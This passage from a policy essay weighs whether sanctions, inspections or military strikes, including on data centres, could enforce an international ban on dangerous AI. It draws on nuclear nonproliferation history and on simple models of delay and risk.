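| 1 | No nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, with or without superintelligence | Sanctions, then armed action through the UN |
| 2 | No conventional war against another state | Sanctions, then armed action through the UN |
| 3 | No declaring a state of war with another state | Possibly sanctions |
| 4 | To end existing international conflicts by negotiation | Possibly sanctions |
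| 5 | To end existing internal conflicts by negotiation | Possibly sanctions |

So this treaty also relies on force, at least for its most important promises. A state could join by accepting only the third protocol, which would be easy because hardly any state declares war any more.

In a revised version with the same title, Carayannis and Draper (2022) moved the bans on war into the main text and kept one optional protocol, on ending internal conflicts. They also added a separate convention against cyberweapons and superintelligence weapons. Complaints would go to the UN. Carayannis and Draper write that the treaty would be enforceable under Article 2 of the UN Charter, but that article mainly sets out principles. The powers to enforce them are in Articles 41 and 42, where the veto applies.

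Carayannis and Draper rely mostly on conforming instrumentalism, a theory from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla. He studied American and British archives to find out why the two countries joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and found a mixture of self-interest and social pressure. American officials worried about the "court of public opinion" and wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union did. British officials thought a civilised state should lead. On this theory, once enough governments had joined a peace treaty, the rest would join to protect their standing.

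This is decent evidence about why governments sign treaties, but weaker evidence about whether they obey them. The proposed convention on cyberweapons and AI closely follows the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining that convention. Carayannis and Draper also hope that a superintelligence might respect their treaty as a sign of what humanity wants, but the Geneva archives offer almost no evidence about that.

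### Inspectors without soldiers

Unarmed inspectors have had some success in limiting weapons. By July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Almost every country has joined, although Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining. More than 30 states have at some time explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them now.

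*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) points out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the International Atomic Energy Agency has the power to enforce anything. But an agency can make cheating less attractive by making it harder to hide. That is enough for states that would comply if they were sure their neighbours would too.

Chemical weapons are a weaker analogy for AI than nuclear weapons are. Most armies could give up nerve gas fairly easily because it is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, but they will find autonomous drones harder to give up.

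### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. When they asked to see two suspect sites in 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

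North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, after a crisis in which the United States considered bombing its reactor. In return, an American-led consortium was to send 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and build two modern reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice period ten years earlier.

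North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and tightened them after later tests. By the end of 2017, the sanctions banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests.

North Korea's leaders wanted a bomb whatever their neighbours did, so they were not in a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint would have left them facing the much stronger American and South Korean armed forces without one. A small state that saw AI weapons as its only protection might reason the same way.

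Export controls failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons because it had its own uranium, could build its own reactor, and bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. AI may be easier to control, since North Korea can't make advanced chips. But it could smuggle them, rent computing power abroad under a false name, or steal a finished model.

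Inducements worked best, because the 1994 deal held back North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. But the promised reactors fell years behind schedule and North Korea also pursued uranium, so each government could accuse the other of cheating. Reputation seems to have mattered least. Carayannis and Draper write that rejecting their treaty would isolate North Korea further, but it was already among the most isolated countries in the world when it built the bomb.

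This does not show that force would have succeeded. The United States had the aircraft to attack North Korea, but successive presidents decided against a war that could have devastated Seoul. An international AI body with its own army would have faced the same choice.

### Force held by others

North Korea was an exception, but not all the states that gave up the bomb did so freely. Bell et al. (2023) credit American coercion and persuasion with ending nuclear programmes in West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. Nobody bombed these countries, but all except Sweden depended openly on American military protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. American pressure on South Korea in the 1970s put the alliance in question. The threat to withdraw protection was an unusual kind of military leverage, and it would not work on a state without a protector.

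In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe et al. argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could spread so widely only because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce some states into complying. They could do this only because most other states complied voluntarily. If Coe et al. are right, neither inspectors nor threats would have been enough alone. Voluntary compliance left few difficult cases, and the superpowers' strength helped to deal with those.

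Chip controls also depend on armed states. Many of the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, within easy reach of Chinese missiles, and American forces help deter an attack on them. Forethought suggests that other countries could pressure the United States by refusing it chips or lithography machines, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would then be threatening the country that protects them.

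An unarmed AI body could probably enforce its limits on most small and medium-sized states if the United States and China both backed it. The two would have to agree on whom to pressure, but the body would not need to command their forces. Such agreement does not always last. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, describes Russia and China as "spoilers" of nuclear nonproliferation sanctions they once supported. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries have since set up a monitoring team outside the UN.

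## Does force stop a forbidden programme?

If sanctions on a forbidden AI project lost support, as those on North Korea have, members could still attack the project. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and 2007 on the nuclear sites of states that had no nuclear weapons. The table lists the main attacks since 1981. Experts dispute most estimates of how long an attack delays a nuclear programme, because the delay depends on what the government does over the following years.

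| Attack | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Reactor destroyed before it ever ran | Disputed, from 15 years to almost none |
| American-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Some plants badly damaged, others missed or unknown | Programme ended, but only with the inspections that followed |
| United States and Britain on Iraq (Desert Fox), December 1998 | One plant linked to nuclear work | Probably none |
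| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Unfinished reactor destroyed | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Stuxnet software on Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | From almost none to two years |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Most known enrichment machines | From a few months to two years |
| United States and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | Entrances at Natanz, a heavy-water plant | No reliable estimate |

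### Osirak

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes on 7 June 1981. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said the strike had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years.

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* argues that the raid delayed Iraq very little, because this type of reactor was bad at making plutonium. The CIA estimated the reactor's output at about 1 kilogram a year, while Iraqi, French and Israeli estimates were 2, 4 and 8 kilograms. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To collect enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians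 worked there all the time, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly, and France could have cut off the fuel.

After the raid, Saddam freed Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their new factories.

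*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor had mixed effects. The raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates Saddam's order for a bomb to December 1979, before the raid, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accused of lying or exaggerating. On either account, the effort became much larger and better hidden after the raid. The US State Department's intelligence branch warned that the raid might do more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

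The raid still has defenders. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that events after the strikes on Iraq and Syria delayed both programmes much longer than the physical damage alone would have. Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans for 1,000 more. It had also not finished designing a weapon, so Reiter doubts that it would have had a bomb by 1991 even with the reactor intact.

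The raid probably closed off one slow route to a bomb, but the outside world lost sight of the programme. An AI body could likewise lose more than it gained if its members bombed a data centre that inspectors were already watching.

### Disarming Iraq

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft attacked Iraq's nuclear programme but could not find most of it. American planners started with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later discovered more than 20.

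In April 1991 the Security Council told Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons before it could sell oil freely again. IAEA inspectors handled the nuclear sites, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi guards trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about bomb design. Even so, by early 1994 the inspectors had removed all the uranium and plutonium that Iraq could have used in a weapon. They also supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, many of which the bombing had missed.

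The inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War are the best evidence that force can help to end a programme. Iraq admitted the inspectors because it had just lost the war, and the threat of more strikes helped to keep them there. In January 1993, after Iraq had obstructed the inspections, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah plant near Baghdad, which had survived the war largely intact. But nobody is going to defeat the United States or China in a war before inspecting them, so an AI body would rarely have such leverage.

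Desert Fox, by contrast, ended the inspections. Iraq had stopped cooperating during 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British strikes. They did not return until November 2002. Fuhrmann finds that only one target, a plant that held machine tools for making centrifuges, had any bearing on nuclear weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The strikes therefore did not delay a bomb, and for nearly four years no inspectors were in Iraq to report that the programme was gone.

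### Syria and Stuxnet

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had been there, and there is no sign that it tried again. This is probably the clearest success on the list. Syria had a single vulnerable building and could not easily have replaced it without foreign help. Civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody knows whether the strike alone would have stopped the programme for good.

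Stuxnet, software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It made centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly while operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials privately estimated that this delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, but outside experts doubted the estimate because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. After a Belarusian security company discovered the software in 2010, Iran knew what to look for.

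Similar software could quietly spoil an AI training run, which is one step in the sabotage plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. But developers closely watch how fast a model is learning and can usually restart from an earlier saved version. They would probably lose less time than Iran's engineers, who had to make new machines.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The group saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those three plants.

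Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's programme varied widely. An early American military intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In July the Pentagon said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. American intelligence agencies had concluded that spring that Iran was not building a weapon, so nobody could say when a bomb would have been ready without the strikes.

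Iran's existing stock of enriched uranium matters more than the centrifuges it lost. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board dated 4 June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began. Weapons need about 90 per cent. The agency usually counts about 42 kilograms of the 60 per cent material as enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for about ten. About 99 per cent of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent. A hidden hall with fewer than 200 advanced centrifuges could enrich enough for one bomb in about a month.

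The IAEA cannot say how much of this uranium is left or where it is. Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images had shown regular traffic around an entrance before the second war.

On 12 June 2025, Iran also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. They have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it inside the tunnel complex, which the bombing heavily damaged. The institute also says Iran might rebuild its centrifuge programme in a second set of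 tunnels, at Pickaxe Mountain.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, in a much wider war. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. The agency had stopped inspections when the first campaign began in June 2025, and by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi signed a deal in Cairo that September to restore inspections, but it lasted only ten weeks. In the months before the June 2026 report, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, although the 2025 strikes had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France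 and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites.

Iran almost certainly has far less enrichment capacity than it had before June 2025. But other governments know far less about what remains, and after two military campaigns they still have not accounted for the material that would take Iran most of the way to a bomb.

### When strikes have worked

After the 2007 raid on Syria, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to collect every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941. They also included cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. They then studied the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids delayed the targeted programmes modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

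*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains why Iraq and Syria were easier targets than Iran would be. Each had concentrated its programme in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. A strike could also scare off those suppliers, as when France declined to rebuild Osirak. Iran had scattered its sites and employed enough of its own engineers to rebuild them.

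The evidence is thin, because the peacetime record up to 2007 consists of just two Israeli raids. Governments also tend to choose targets they think they can destroy, so the average result may make force look more effective than it is. They also choose targets among their enemies. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme if they expected its owner to use the bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. An impartial AI body might have to bomb a friendly country for breaking a treaty, which no government has yet done.

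The stage of the programme also seems to matter. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a country with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A country halfway to making its own fuel might give up or continue, since a strike makes a bomb more expensive but also gives leaders a new reason to want one. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and may decide it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack. This is a hypothesis drawn from a handful of cases, though the Syrian and Iraqi examples fit it fairly well.

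If this holds for AI, force would work best against a small state that had imported its chips and hired foreign engineers, and worst against the United States or China, which have the researchers, the money and much of the industry to start again. In Fuhrmann and Kreps's cases, strikes were also most effective early, when the attacker has the weakest legal case and usually the weakest evidence.

### Bombing a data centre

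Large data centres are much easier targets than Iran's tunnels. On 8 October 2026 a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire at a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, Russia. Yandex is one of the country's largest internet companies. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports that the site, which held two of the company's supercomputers, stopped working completely. No one was hurt. Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026) reports that connections to Yandex's network fell to around 70 per cent of normal. Yandex moved work to its other four data centres but warned that customers might be unable to add computing capacity.

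By the next morning, drones had also hit a site in Kaluga. Yandex said the strike had "completely disabled" several modules and that it could not say when the equipment would work again (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). A third site, in Vladimir, reportedly shut down on 11 October, though The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026) relies on a Telegram channel for this. If the channel was right, drones had stopped all or part of three of the company's five data centres in four days. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes major disruption to daily life across Russia.

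The strikes show that drones can stop a data centre deep inside a nuclear-armed country, but because Russia and Ukraine were already at war, it remains unclear whether a country at peace would dare to try it. A strike might interrupt AI training for longer than it interrupted Yandex's services, because Yandex could shift websites and files to spare machines within hours, whereas a training run that fills a whole building would need thousands of idle chips elsewhere.

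The interruption would be longer still if the owner could not buy new chips. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak probably did more lasting harm to that project than the bombs did, and an AI treaty's export controls could likewise prevent rebuilding. Neither measure is enough alone, since an outsider could keep using its existing chips under export controls or order replacements after an air strike. Members who used both could make the loss permanent for a country without a chip industry.

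### What survives the strike

A partly trained AI model resembles Iran's enriched uranium in that both store months of expensive work in something small enough to hide, but the model is much easier to move. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. A 10-terabyte checkpoint would take a little over two hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

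A strike delays a training run much less if the state has a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, stored elsewhere. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and uses 80,000 of them, all in one building, for a 90-day training run. On day 60 a strike destroys the building. With a recent checkpoint, the state can resume the run on its other 20,000 chips. The remaining work would have taken 30 days on 80,000 chips and takes 120 days on 20,000, so the run finishes 90 days late. Without a checkpoint, the state has to start again and needs 360 days, so it finishes 330 days late.

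Better training methods shorten the delay further. If a strike leaves a share s of the chips, and the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the surviving chips can do what the whole stock could do before after

ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

Barnett's range for g, from 3 to 60, gives the following delays for a state that cannot replace its chips.

| Chips that survive | Delay if g is 3 | Delay if g is 60 |
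|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 18 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 25 months | 7 months |
| 1% | 50 months | 13 months |

A state that spread its chips equally over ten sites would be in the second row if attackers found nine and destroyed eight. The attackers would have to find nearly every site to reach the bottom row, and coalition aircraft did not come close to doing that in Iraq in 1991. The table may understate the effect of force, since researchers also need chips to discover better methods, and a strike would slow that work. It may also overstate the effect, because the state could copy methods that researchers elsewhere had published.

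Repeated strikes could in principle enforce a ban by delaying a programme again and again. If each strike delayed the programme by 18 months, members would need seven to cover ten years. If each had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all seven would succeed would be 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. Later attacks would probably be harder.

Delay is still useful if members can use the time. Eighteen months might be enough to negotiate inspections, build defences against the system or wait for a change of government. Bombing has a much poorer record of ending programmes than of delaying them. Iraq's programme ended after a military defeat, with inspectors on the ground and sanctions in force. Syria's ended after one raid because it depended on one reactor, whereas a state with copies of its model in several cities would not depend on a single site.

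### How sure an attacker must be

Let q be the chance that a building contains a forbidden project. If it does, a strike prevents harm worth V. If it does not, the strike does extra harm H by destroying a hospital's records, say, or a bank's computers. Either way, the attack costs K in money, lives and the risk of retaliation. The strike makes sense on average only if

qV > K + (1 − q)H, or equally q > (K + H)/(V + H).

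With V at 100, K at 10 and H at 20 (invented units), q has to be above 30/120, or 25 per cent. But if the state has a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere and the strike brings only a short delay, V might be 20, which raises the threshold to 30/40, or 75 per cent. With V at 10, not even certainty would justify the attack. A government that is 60 per cent sure of what is in the building therefore can't tell whether its evidence is good enough if it has no idea whether copies of the checkpoint exist.

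Governments often have better evidence of what a machine can do than of what it is for. Before the 2007 raid on a building in Syria, the CIA had photographs of the interior and was highly confident that the building housed a reactor. It had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the site, partly for that reason, and Israel bombed it instead. Satellites and purchase records could likewise reveal 50,000 chips in a warehouse without showing what they were computing.

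The United States applied a lower standard in August 1998, when it fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. Officials said the factory was linked to nerve gas, and their main physical evidence was a soil sample from near the site. Some government analysts doubted the link, and nobody has since produced convincing proof of it. The factory had made a large share of Sudan's medicines. An international body could as easily make a similar mistake by striking a data centre that serves hospitals.

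Several independent signs are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose that only 5 per cent of large data centres in a country contain a forbidden project. Spies then intercept a message from one centre, of a kind 20 times as likely to come from a forbidden project as from a harmless one. The odds that this centre contains a forbidden project rise from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51 per cent. If a separate sign, such as an unexplained purchase of specialised equipment, is five times as likely from a forbidden project, the chance rises to 84 per cent, which passes the 75 per cent threshold. Two reports from the same informant would not pass it, because the second would add almost nothing.

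MIRI's draft treaty would spare attackers much of this work, because they would have to prove only a training run's size, not its purpose. But it would also let them bomb many harmless training runs.

The most reliable evidence comes from people inside the facility, as French technicians were at Osirak. A body could require its members to demand an inspection before any strike that could wait. It could also require them to treat a refusal as one sign among several of a forbidden programme, since Saddam obstructed inspectors for years after he had given up his weapons. Even good inspections may not prevent an attack. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded 13 days later.

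## Does the threat of force prevent war or cause it?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 2003, so the United States and Britain could be wrong about its programmes without putting their own cities at risk. An AI body that threatened North Korea, Russia or China would not have that safety. The threat might persuade the target to give up a forbidden project without a fight, or frighten it into attacking first.

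A threat of force can prevent war by making the target's project look hopeless. Suppose a strike carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war and the target gives in to the threat nine times out of ten. Members then strike in only one case in ten, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. If the target gives in only one time in four, the overall risk is 7.5 per cent. Neither figure includes the risk that the threat itself starts a war.

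### How a threat can start a war

States that arm for their own safety often frighten their neighbours, who arm in turn and leave everyone less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A force built to bomb data centres worsens both problems. Missiles that could get through Russian air defences to a data centre could also reach a radar station or a command bunker, and Russian officers would have to plan for that regardless of any promises in the body's charter.

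A state may also attack because it fears that it will soon be too weak to resist. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon traced such preventive wars to a rising state's inability to make a credible promise that it won't exploit its strength later. Suppose everything in dispute between two states is worth 100. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today and would lose 30 in the fighting, so war is worth 60 − 30 = 30 to it. If it waits until its rival has superintelligence, it expects to keep only 20, so it fights. It would prefer a deal that left it 40, but the rival would have no reason to honour the deal once it was stronger.

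Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If the declining state would lose 500 in a nuclear war, it will not start one to save 40 or 60. But it might consider a limited strike on one data centre, which would lose it 5 and carry a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the strike would preserve its position at 60, it is worth 60 − 5 − 25 = 30, which again beats waiting. At a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the strike is worth only 5 and the state waits. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND similarly expects great-power wars to remain the easiest to deter because the losses are obvious, while smaller or deniable attacks look safer and can escalate.

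Fearon, in another chapter of the same volume, doubts that waiting would be so dangerous. He thinks AGI could not make any state highly confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in one strike, because nobody can rehearse such an attack and the defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random or smuggle bombs in by sea. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that armies quickly find ways to counter new weapons, as they did in Ukraine with jammers and netting against drones. He expects that preventive war over AGI is unlikely if leaders understand this.

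A frightened leader acts on what he believes, which may be wrong. Mueller therefore advises whichever country leads in AI not to exaggerate the military power AI will bring. This advice conflicts with MIRI's strategy, which needs leaders to be afraid before they will sign a ban. A leader who believes that superintelligence will be decisive has a strong reason to join a treaty, but an equally strong reason to attack if talks fail.

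Governments also misread one another. An engineer who finds foreign software in a data centre's power supply can't easily tell whether it is meant to spy, to stop one training run or to black out the country before a war. In January 1995 Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could order a launch. Norway had told Moscow about the rocket weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars start because leaders decide to fight them, not by accident. Misreading is probably most dangerous when a leader already expects an attack.

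A leader with few nuclear weapons also fears that an enemy's first strike might destroy them all, which gives him a reason to use them while he still can. Under a law North Korea adopted in September 2022, its nuclear forces strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. If American missiles destroyed a North Korean data centre that shared power lines or cables with that system, officers in Pyongyang might lose contact with their missile units, even if the attackers saw it as a limited strike on some computers.

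### Weighing an AI catastrophe against a nuclear war

The earlier calculation about North Korea assumed that a strike was certain to stop the training run. To drop that assumption, let x now be the amount by which a strike lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and y the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war. The strike reduces expected harm only if

x × (harm of the AI catastrophe) > y × (harm of the nuclear war).

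Here x is p times e, where p is the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe without the strike, and e is the chance that the strike would prevent that catastrophe altogether.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion, mostly by famine. With those figures, a strike makes sense only if y is less than 1.6 (8/5) times x. The table sets e at 20 per cent for everyone, an invented figure, and takes p from three published views.

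| Whose estimate of the danger | p | x | Highest acceptable y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares (near certainty, taken here as 95%) | 95% | 19% | 30% |
| Median AI researcher in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues | 5% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They and the researchers were judging the danger that AI in general poses over many years, so the figures in the last two rows are probably too high for any single project.

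Most of the dispute is about x. Even if these people agreed about everything else, including that bombing a Russian data centre would raise the risk of nuclear war by 5 percentage points, only Yudkowsky and Soares would support the strike. Their estimate of the danger is 250 times the superforecasters'. Public arguments about airstrikes tend to dwell on nuclear war, but raising y from 1 to 10 per cent would change the decision only in the middle row.

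However, sharing Yudkowsky's fear does not by itself justify a strike. Someone who puts p at 95 per cent may also expect the target to finish the run six months later from a hidden copy. If that person puts e at 1 per cent, x is just under 1 per cent and the highest acceptable risk of nuclear war is about 1.5 per cent, close to the figure for the median researcher.

Counting future generations changes the result too. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as a nuclear war that leaves survivors, even the superforecasters' figure would justify a strike with a 76 per cent chance of causing such a war. Few people would accept that conclusion, which may be a reason to distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm.

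### Letting Moscow and Beijing have the bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed the air force's plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but no surrender. Soviet armies could still have advanced into Western Europe.

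American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Some American officers still wanted to strike the Soviet Union, and in September 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". NSC-68, the Truman administration's main strategy paper of that year, rejected a surprise attack because it probably would not force a surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant.

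In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would join in, or at least accept, an American attack on China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that a Chinese bomb would change little, because China would remain far weaker than the United States and would know that using the bomb meant its own destruction. On 15 September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack.

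Both decisions look right today, since neither country has used a nuclear weapon in war. The officials who wanted to strike had overestimated x. But a nuclear weapon does no damage until someone uses it, so the United States could let its rivals build one and then deter them from using it. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, nobody could prevent the harm once it was built. The Cold War is more reassuring to people who expect superintelligence to stay under its makers' control.

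By 1969 China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them, and Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. American officials discouraged the idea. China kept its weapons, but the threat seems to have helped bring it back to border talks, which opened in October. The threat also led Chinese leaders to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert that month, when a false alarm could have been very dangerous.

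### Korea in 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began to unload fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The US defence secretary, William Perry, had the Pentagon prepare a plan to bomb the site. He was confident that the plan would work but much less sure what North Korea would do next, because its artillery could hit Seoul.

Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* (1997) that commanders told President Bill Clinton they expected a war with North Korea to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, not counting civilians. Clinton chose to seek sanctions instead, though North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war.

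The Pentagon therefore wanted more troops in South Korea before any sanctions began, to deter an attack. But the reinforcements might have caused one. North Korean officers had watched the United States spend months building up its army before the 1991 Gulf War, and one of them told an American officer at the border that the North would not allow a build-up there.

On 16 June Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many troops to send when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme and let inspectors stay. That offer led to the eight-year freeze.

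Supporters of force can point out that Kim made his offer while the United States was preparing for war. Their opponents can reply that he had wanted talks with Washington for years and needed a way to back down without humiliation, which Carter's visit gave him. Both sides are probably partly right. The threat gave Kim a reason to compromise, but it nearly started a war that nobody in Washington wanted, against a country that had at most one or two bombs.

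### How far the war with Iran spread

The two recent campaigns against Iran offer a rough comparison, though their effects on its nuclear programme were uncertain. In June 2025 the United States hit three nuclear sites and told Iran it did not seek to overthrow the government. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began the next day.

The attack of 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of senior officials. Iran responded with drone attacks on American bases, Israel, several Gulf states and a British air base in Cyprus, according to the New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls’ Elementary School in Iran*. Almost nine months later, Khamenei's son led the country, Iran was still striking American forces, and few oil tanker crews dared to use the Strait of Hormuz, as O'Connor (2026)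 reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. By then the United States had hit more than 13,000 targets.

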